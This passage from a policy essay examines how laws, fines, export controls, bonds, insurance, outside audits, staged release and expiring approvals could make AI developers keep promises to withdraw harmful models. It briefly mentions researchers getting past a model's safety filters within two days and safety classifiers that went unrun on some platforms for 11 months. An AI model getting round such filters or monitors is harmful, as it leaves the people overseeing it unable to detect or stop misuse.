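Lawmakers in both states cut the penalties before the laws took effect. An earlier draft of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million. New York cut its own maximums by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer can be fined for failing to report an incident or failing to comply with its own framework, among other violations listed in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026). Only the attorney general can sue under the RAISE Act, so an injured customer would have to rely on other law.

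New York has one provision that resembles a licence. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from operating their most advanced models in the state unless they file a statement about their owners and contacts and pay a share of the regulator's costs. But the regulator can't refuse a filing because a model is unsafe, and a developer that never files pays $1,000 a day.

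New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit for AI cases on November 17, a week after another state office opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed second version of the Act would require independent audits and give regulators more authority over how companies develop models.

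Hochul has said New York could also require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). California's legislature passed a similar requirement in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Developers of hosted models can already switch them off, so such a rule would add little unless it also specified who could order the developer to do so, and when.

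### When a broken promise counts as deception

American law on deceptive statements may also apply to a broken safety promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. A developer could face FTC action if it advertised its readiness to withdraw a harmful model and then kept selling the model after the agreed trigger for withdrawal occurred.

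The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook settled a case over broken privacy promises in 2012 and paid no fine. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. A penalty that large would worry any developer, but it came seven years after the settlement, which is several times the commercial life of an AI model.

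An FTC case would also be weak if the promise was vague, the developer had reserved the right to change it, or it appeared only in a technical document that customers don't read. Most published safety frameworks have at least one of these features.

Investors have separate protection against misleading statements. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that, after the first 737 MAX crash, it had misled investors about the aircraft's safety. The charges did not cover Boeing's decision to keep the aircraft flying. Similarly, a developer that openly announced it was keeping a harmful model in service would not have deceived its investors.

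Small fines under state consumer law can add up to large totals. New York law sets a maximum of $5,000 for each deceptive act, according to a State Senate page. If a court counted a separate violation for each of 100,000 misled subscribers, the maximum would be $500 million, though it might count only one violation or award far less.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act also ban false statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. A sincere promise would usually fall within the exception. But a developer that breaks its framework commits a separate violation, which good faith doesn't excuse. So California and New York can punish a developer that meant its promise at launch but changed its mind when withdrawal became expensive, which they often can't do under the law on deception.

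### Export controls as a power to withdraw

In June 2026, a US government order restricted foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular advanced AI model.

The government did not publish its legal reasoning, but the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Regulations under that law let the Commerce Department require a single company, by letter, to get a licence for a particular product if there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will get it. Reuters reported that the commerce secretary's letter to Anthropic cited such a risk. The regulations can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which would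 explain why the order covered Anthropic's foreign staff.

Anthropic might have had a reasonable argument against the order. Its users receive only the model's answers, not its weights, and the Commerce Department has generally distinguished between exporting software and letting a foreigner use it on a remote server. But Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the argument went untested. A lawsuit would have been difficult, because the 2018 law exempts most export decisions from the usual court review of whether an agency acted reasonably. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would defy an order to test a legal theory.

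Officials can defend this much discretion because they can't list every dangerous ability in advance, and some of their evidence may be secret. An attacker could also exploit a serious weakness before a hearing is over. Fable 5 was offline in under five hours, whereas the FDA took four years to remove the drug Makena after its trial failed, partly because the company was entitled to a hearing.

The case against the June order is that nobody outside the government knew what standard the government had applied. Anthropic pointed out that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies action. It also said that the Commerce Department's AI testers examined both Fable 5's launch safeguards and the new ones, and found both extremely strong. If so, one part of the department thought highly of the safeguards that another part had treated as grounds for an emergency. The government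 was also in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's designation, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the order was a safety decision or pressure in a separate dispute.

Unpredictability also makes the power a weaker deterrent. Suppose an order would cost a developer $1 billion. If the developer has a 30% chance of receiving one when it ignores a dangerous fault and a 5% chance when it deals with the fault properly, good conduct saves it $250 million on average. If unpredictable officials raise the 5% chance to 20%, good conduct saves only $100 million. Developers can therefore fear an arbitrary regulator and still have little reason to behave well. Researchers may also hesitate to report a weakness if a minor finding could get a model withdrawn for everyone.

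Congress could make suspensions much less arbitrary while keeping most of their speed. It could let officials suspend a model immediately for, say, 14 days, but require them to give written reasons within three days and persuade an independent panel before extending the suspension. The panel could examine secret evidence in private. Export controls would still be the wrong tool for many harms, because they concern foreign access and national security. They offer no obvious way to withdraw a chatbot that encourages delusions in American users.

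### The executive order and the White House Accord

On June 2, ten days before the Fable 5 order, President Trump signed an executive order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. According to Anthropic, the executive order set up a clearinghouse through which government agencies handle information about software vulnerabilities, and the company has agreed to take part. That should help officials learn about dangerous weaknesses sooner. But officials used export controls to try to get Fable 5 taken down, which suggests that the executive order had not given them a more direct way to do it.

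On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

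The Accord is voluntary, so missing the deadline is not itself illegal, but a company may still have reasons to comply. A company that falsely claimed to have met its commitments could be accused of deception, and one that ignored them might find officials less patient the next time they had concerns about a model. Sarepta paused its gene therapy after an informal request for much the same reason. This pressure depends on who is in office, though, and a promise about a model released today may need to hold under a different administration.

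### Would the fines change the decision?

The incentive condition shows how large a fine must be to make a developer withdraw a harmful model. Suppose withdrawal would cost $120 million, the authorities catch half of all failures to withdraw, and the developer would lose nothing else by failing to withdraw. The fine must then exceed $240 million to change the developer's decision. The table compares that figure with the legal maximums for a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue.

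| Legal maximum | Fine | Expected fine | Does it exceed $120 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, or a first violation in New York | $1 million | $0.5 million | No |
| Later violation in New York | $3 million | $1.5 million | No |
| EU, 3% of worldwide revenue | $1.5 billion | $750 million | Yes |

Better detection can't make the state fines an effective deterrent, since even a developer certain to be caught would rather pay $3 million than lose $120 million. Fines for several violations at once wouldn't deter it much more, since a developer that broke its framework, failed to report the incident and lied about both might pay $7 million in New York. A lawsuit by the attorney general could cost the developer more through bad publicity, but that effect is hard to predict.

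The European maximum is large enough in this example, but the actual fine could be too small. The Commission doesn't have to impose the maximum, and at a tenth of it the expected fine would be $75 million. The maximum also depends on the previous year's revenue, which can be much lower than current revenue for companies growing as fast as AI developers. If the developer had earned $7 billion the year before, the maximum would be $210 million and the expected fine would be $105 million, which is slightly too little.

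The authorities also have to prove a breach of the law, which is harder than noticing that a model does harm. A developer that doesn't voluntarily withdraw a model hasn't necessarily broken the AI Act. Its position would be much weaker if it ignored a Commission request under Article 93, so the Commission's willingness to make such requests may matter more than the size of its fines.

Even then, the European fine might not be enough to make a developer withdraw its most important model. If withdrawal would cost $2 billion, a $1.5 billion fine would be cheaper, and Article 101 sets the same 3% limit on fines for ignoring a request to withdraw. Few large companies would openly defy the Commission, which might fine them again if they persisted. But a law that relies on fines to get a company's main product withdrawn needs a higher limit, or a penalty that grows each day the model stays in use.

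## Bonds, insurance, outside audits and approvals that expire

A developer pays a fine only after officials discover and prove that it broke its promise. It can make the promise more believable by giving something up before release. It might deposit money that it will lose if it fails to withdraw a harmful model, or let someone else decide whether the release continues. Regulators and large customers could also require such arrangements.

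### Money the developer stands to lose

Rulers once backed treaties by handing over relatives as hostages. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that companies similarly back their promises by giving a partner something they would hate to lose. The best hostage is worth a lot to the giver but little to the holder, so the holder isn't tempted to invent a breach to keep it.

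*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) describes hostage posting as a game. One player decides whether to trust another, who gains R by honouring the trust and a larger amount, T, by abusing it. The first player foresees the abuse and refuses, which leaves both worse off than honest cooperation would. Suppose the second player first hands over a hostage, something they value at K and lose only if they abuse the trust. If K is greater than T − R, they do better by being honest, so the first player can trust them.

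In the earlier example of a developer with 120,000 customers, withdrawal in month 12 would cost $72 million and the expected penalty for breaking the promise would be $40 million, so the developer would gain $32 million by breaking it. If the developer were certain to lose its bond for doing so, a bond slightly above $32 million would be enough to remove that gain. Because there is only a 40% chance that anyone discovers the breach, the bond has to exceed $80 million.

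A bank could hold the money in escrow, an account that neither side controls. If the account paid 4% a year and the developer could have earned 10% elsewhere, an $80 million bond would cost it about $10 million over two years, provided it kept its promise. The bond would cost much more to a developer that expected to break its promise, so willingness to post one is also evidence that the developer expects to keep it, which Raub calls the signalling effect.

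*A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposed a different kind of bond for activities that might damage the environment. A company would deposit the best current estimate of the largest damage it could do. It would get the money back, with part of the interest, only if it proved that the damage had not happened and would not happen. This gives the company a reason to investigate its own risks, which the law often does not do.

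Cornwell and Costanza (1994), in *An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system*, compare an environmental bond to the deposit on a glass bottle. They tested the bond with a computer game in which players ran a polluting company for 60 simulated years. At first, players paid for damage afterwards, in amounts that were partly random. At some point between years 20 and 40, the game switched to a bond. Players then earned more profit for each unit of waste. But the bond always came later in the game, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

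A bond that covers the worst case would be impractical for the most capable AI models. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and no developer could deposit that much. Perrings points out in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research* that nobody can calculate the probabilities of different outcomes for an unprecedented activity. If the developer loses its bond as soon as the harm occurs, the bond gives it no further reason to withdraw the model.

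A bond that secures only the promise to withdraw avoids these problems. Its size depends on the developer's profits, which accountants can estimate, and the developer can still keep its money by withdrawing the model after the harm has begun. But the bond gives the developer another reason to hide the event that triggers withdrawal, so someone outside the company has to be able to detect that event.

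### The record of mine bonds

American mining companies have to restore the land they dig up, but many have gone bankrupt or left without doing so. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land in the West, could require bonds from 1981 but rarely did in that decade. By July 2004 it had identified 48 abandoned mining operations that its later, stricter policy should have covered. Restoring 43 of them would cost about $136 million, according to *Hardrock Mining* (2005), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. Bonds and other guarantees covered $69 million of that. Some operators had never provided a guarantee, some guarantees were too small, and some of the companies that had issued them were bankrupt.

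Stricter rules seem to have helped. Since 2001 operators have had to cover the full estimated cost before they start digging, and since 2006 the bureau's state directors have had to certify each year that the estimates are adequate. In November 2007 the bureau reported a shortfall of $28 million at 52 operations. GAO's *Hardrock Mining* put the shortfall at $61 million, because the bureau had subtracted surpluses at some mines from deficits at others. GAO's *Hardrock Mining* (2019) reports that by October 2017 the bureau held more than $3 billion and was about $11 million short of its own estimate of the costs.

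Coal has a worse record, partly because some states accept a *self-bond*, in which a company guarantees the work with only its own finances. Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* found that bankrupt companies owed $2.4 billion of the $3.86 billion in self-bonds then outstanding. Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine ‘self-bonds’* reported that some state regulators had let struggling companies keep their self-bonds for fear of worsening the companies' difficulties. The mining industry's association replied that GAO had not named any self-bonded company that failed to restore its land, Courthouse News reported. The public may have been lucky, since several companies had to provide safer guarantees before they could leave bankruptcy.

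A pooled fund can fail too. West Virginia has $1.1 billion in bonds and state funds for restoration work that could cost $2.3 billion to $3.6 billion, according to West Virginia University (2024). The state warned in court that one company's collapse could overwhelm its fund, according to DeSmog's *Exposed* (2020).

An AI developer's self-bond would be especially weak, because withdrawing its main model would lower the company's value just when somebody needed to collect. Cash in escrow, or a guarantee from a bank that doesn't depend heavily on AI companies, would be safer.

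A bond's wording also affects whether and how quickly it pays out. British builders often provide a conditional bond, which pays only after the client proves both the builder's default and the final loss. According to the trade magazine *Building*, the Court of Appeal held in a 1994 case that a builder's insolvency was not a default, so the client could not claim on the bond for the event it feared most. A bank pays an *on-demand bond* without proof of fault, which is faster but allows unfair claims. For an AI model, a named expert could certify within two days that the trigger had occurred and the model was still running. The bank would then pay into a fund for victims, so neither the expert nor the regulator would gain from a false claim.

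Bonds may favour rich companies, which can more easily do without the cash. This is a strong objection to a worst-case bond, which could be as large for a start-up as for OpenAI, but a bond for the withdrawal promise can grow with sales. If the developer in the example had only 2,000 customers, withdrawal would never cost it more than $2.4 million. Start-ups would still pay more to borrow each dollar, so regulators could exempt the smallest ones.

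### What a harmed person has to prove

A person harmed by a model can sue, and the prospect of paying compensation gives the developer a reason to withdraw it. In an American negligence case, the person must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, didn't take reasonable care, and so caused an injury. In a product liability case, they usually have to prove a defect instead of carelessness, but American courts are still working out when software counts as a product. Causation may be the hardest part to prove, because someone who developed delusions while using a chatbot has to show that they probably would not have developed them otherwise. A business that lost only money usually has to rely on its contract, which often limits what the developer owes.

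A revised European directive treats software that goes on sale after December 9, 2026 as a product. An injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a link between them. But a court can presume the defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, which gives companies less reason to delete or withhold records. A company can also be liable for failing to supply a safety update while it still controls the product.

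A court award is worth little if the developer can't pay it. Boyd (2001), in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, describes companies that escaped the cost of pollution through bankruptcy or by selling their assets before anyone sued. A developer could similarly put a risky model in a subsidiary with little money. Boyd's solution is to make companies show in advance that they can pay, through insurance, a bond or other assets. Insurers and banks then have a reason to watch the company closely, because their own money is at risk.

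### How insurance could help or hurt

An insurer could require working classifiers, regular withdrawal drills and prompt incident reports, and charge a developer more if it didn't comply. The insurer would hold the money for claims and pay when an injured person filed one.

But insurance can also make a developer less willing to withdraw a model. In the earlier example, the expected $36 million in compensation was enough to make the developer withdraw in month 12. If an insurer paid 90% of it, the developer would expect to lose $43.6 million by keeping the model ($3.6 million in compensation and $40 million in penalties), compared with $72 million by withdrawing it. The insurer can restore the incentive by refusing to cover harm that occurs more than, say, 24 hours after an agreed trigger if the model is still in use. Victims would then depend on the developer's own money, so a regulator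 might prefer the insurer to pay them and recover the money from the developer.

Insurers have recently been pulling back from covering AI risks. Most older business policies didn't mention AI, so they might cover a loss that the insurer had never considered, which lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three. One removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation arising from generative AI. Another removes cover only for harms such as defamation, and the third applies to products and completed work.

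The definition of generative AI is broad, covering any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. It is less clear how many insurers use the exclusions. Jergler reported in July that more were asking state regulators for permission to use them, while *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a report in September that found that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. In October the head of the insurance broker Marsh said that there had been very few claims so far and that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

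These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, and a business without cover has more reason to ask how quickly the developer would withdraw a faulty model. They are weaker evidence of whether developers can buy insurance.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, points out that an AI error can produce thousands of identical claims at once, and that insurers have few past losses to base prices on. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If their losses are unrelated, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $100 million, and more than 130 would be very unusual. If they all use one model and the same fault affects all of them, the average is still $100 million a year, but it comes from a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss, which few insurers could survive.

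The insurer doesn't have to cover the whole loss, however. American nuclear operators buy a fixed amount of private insurance, and all of them contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more. AI developers could do the same. An insurer with a $500 million limit would still demand monitoring for ordinary harms, but it would lose no more from a $100 billion catastrophe than from a $500 million accident, so it would have too little reason to insist on precautions against the catastrophe.

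### What an auditor would need to see

Outside auditors can make all these arrangements work better by raising the chance that someone discovers a broken promise. In the earlier example, a chance of discovery above 72% would have made the developer withdraw even without a bond.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish an audit of a system's results from *assurance*, which also examines how people built and run it. They tried their assurance method on a document-tagging tool and a system for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. This evidence is early and comes from systems far simpler than a general-purpose model. They also describe a trade-off between outside auditors, who may lack access to important data, and a company's own auditors, who have a conflict of interest.

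An outsider who relies on the developer's summaries can miss serious failures. For 11 months, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms its contractors used. A summary would have listed no flags from those platforms, and a reader could have mistaken that for a lack of problems. An auditor who compared the number of conversations with the number the classifiers had checked would have found the gap immediately.

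| Question | What a developer might report | What an auditor should check |
|---|---|---|
| Does monitoring cover every service? | A list of services with classifiers | Requests received by each service, compared with requests checked |
| Does it find harm? | The number of banned accounts | Examples planted by outsiders, and stored conversations the auditor picks at random |
| Do staff act on warnings? | The average response time | Time-stamped alerts and messages, including cases that staff dismissed |
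| Can the developer withdraw the model? | A statement that a drill succeeded | Requests from the auditor's own accounts during the drill |

Auditors could read stored conversations on the developer's premises, under the same logging rules as the developer's own reviewers. If a customer has zero data retention, there are no stored conversations to sample, so the auditor has to rely on planted examples.

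To run a withdrawal drill, the auditor could send the staff on duty an invented but realistic report of harm without warning them of the date. The auditor should start timing then, because deciding to withdraw a model can take much longer than switching it off. A small group of customers would have agreed to take part, and the developer would cut off their access through every cloud company that sells the model. The auditor would send requests from its own accounts every minute, as Willison's script did in June, and record when the last answer arrived. It would also check whether customers' software moved safely to the fallback and whether the person in charge could act without the chief executive's permission.

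A few successful drills are limited evidence. A developer that passes four in a row could still have a failure rate as high as about 53% on such drills, at 95% confidence. After 20 straight passes, that upper bound falls to 14%. Frequent small drills are therefore more informative than one impressive annual exercise.

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, complains that companies usually commission their own AI audits and that the results are not binding. The companies in the White House Accord, for instance, will hire their own auditors, which gives an auditor who wants to be hired again a reason to be lenient.

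There is good evidence that changing who pays auditors can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, though few people are qualified to audit an advanced model and many of them have worked for the developers.

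### Growing only as fast as the evidence

A developer can also keep withdrawal affordable by limiting how many people use a new model. The table shows how many customers the developer in the earlier example could have before withdrawal cost more than the expected penalty of $40 million.

| Month | Customers without a limit | Most customers at which the developer would still withdraw |
|---|---|---|
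| 2 | 20,000 | 36,000 |
| 6 | 60,000 | 44,000 |
| 12 | 120,000 | 67,000 |
| 18 | 120,000 | 133,000 |

Staying within these limits would cost the developer about $20 million in profit if half the customers it turned away used its older model instead. That is about twice what the $80 million bond would cost the developer, but the limits would expose fewer people to a model that may be harmful.

Evidence from each stage can determine the size of the next. After n conversations without a case of some harm, one can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 3/n of conversations. A next stage with twice as many conversations should therefore produce no more than about six cases, but one with 100 times as many could produce 300. This assumes that monitoring would have detected any case and that later users resemble earlier ones.

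The second assumption often fails, as it did with Anthropic's releases in 2026. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and in June it released Fable 5 to the public. During the first stage Anthropic knew which organisations had the model and could have withdrawn it without disrupting the public. But organisations that use a model to defend software have little reason to attack its filters, so Anthropic could learn little from them about how well Fable 5's filters would withstand attacks by the public. Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's filters within two days. A better intermediate stage would have included many more outsiders with permission to attack the filters.

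Anthropic decided for itself when to move to the next stage, but staged release is a stronger commitment if the developer needs someone else's approval to expand. In the original worked example, a developer that released first to a tenth of its users still needed a credibility of 0.84 to justify early release. If an outside panel has to approve the wider release, the 0.84 applies instead to the probability that the panel stops a harmful model. The panel can stop it by withholding approval, whereas a regulator that wants to withdraw a popular model has to overcome opposition from its developer and customers.

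### Approvals that end unless someone renews them

Most releases continue until someone stops them, but a model whose approval has an expiry date goes out of service unless someone renews the approval. The drug Makena stayed on sale for four years after its trial failed, while the FDA and the drug's owners argued about withdrawing it. If its approval had expired soon after the trial, Makena would have been off the market during the argument, and its owners would have had a strong reason to resolve it quickly.

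Saparning proposes digital certificates for each use of an AI system that expire on a set date and can be revoked earlier. A hospital or insurer could check a certificate automatically before using the system. An authority would issue one only if the system reached a minimum score in each of five areas, including risk, human control and "alignment". Nobody can reliably score alignment from 0 to 100, but an expiry date doesn't depend on the scores. A developer could set one by contract, instructing its cloud partners to stop serving a model on a certain date unless an independent panel renews its approval. The contract would have to prevent the developer from changing that instruction on its own.

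The first approval should be short. Three months would be sensible, because early release in the worked example lost its advantage if withdrawal took longer than about 3.3 months. Later approvals could last longer as evidence accumulates.

Expiry also has a drawback, which is that a sound model may go out of service because the panel is slow. In the worked example, nine models in ten are sound, and losing one after two months forgoes 220 in benefits, so the average loss is 198. One model in ten is harmful, and leaving it in use from then on causes a loss of 2,200, so the average loss is 220. If panels were equally likely to neglect sound and harmful models, expiry would be only slightly better than an open-ended approval. But the developer of a sound model will send its evidence early and keep asking for an answer, so panels should neglect sound models less often, which strengthens the case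 for expiry.

Renewals can become a formality, particularly once thousands of businesses depend on the model. Annual reviews of mine bonds illustrate the risk. GAO found that Forest Service offices generally left the date of their last review blank, and that headquarters would have had to check more than 500 paper files to learn whether the bonds were adequate. The Forest Service has since required offices to enter the date.

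A panel is less likely to renew an approval automatically if the developer has to supply new evidence each time, such as results from a recent drill and tests with planted examples. The panel also needs a less drastic option than ending everyone's access overnight. If an approval lapsed without a known danger, the developer could stop accepting new customers immediately and have 60 days to move existing ones to an older model. If the panel knew of a serious danger, it could end access at once.
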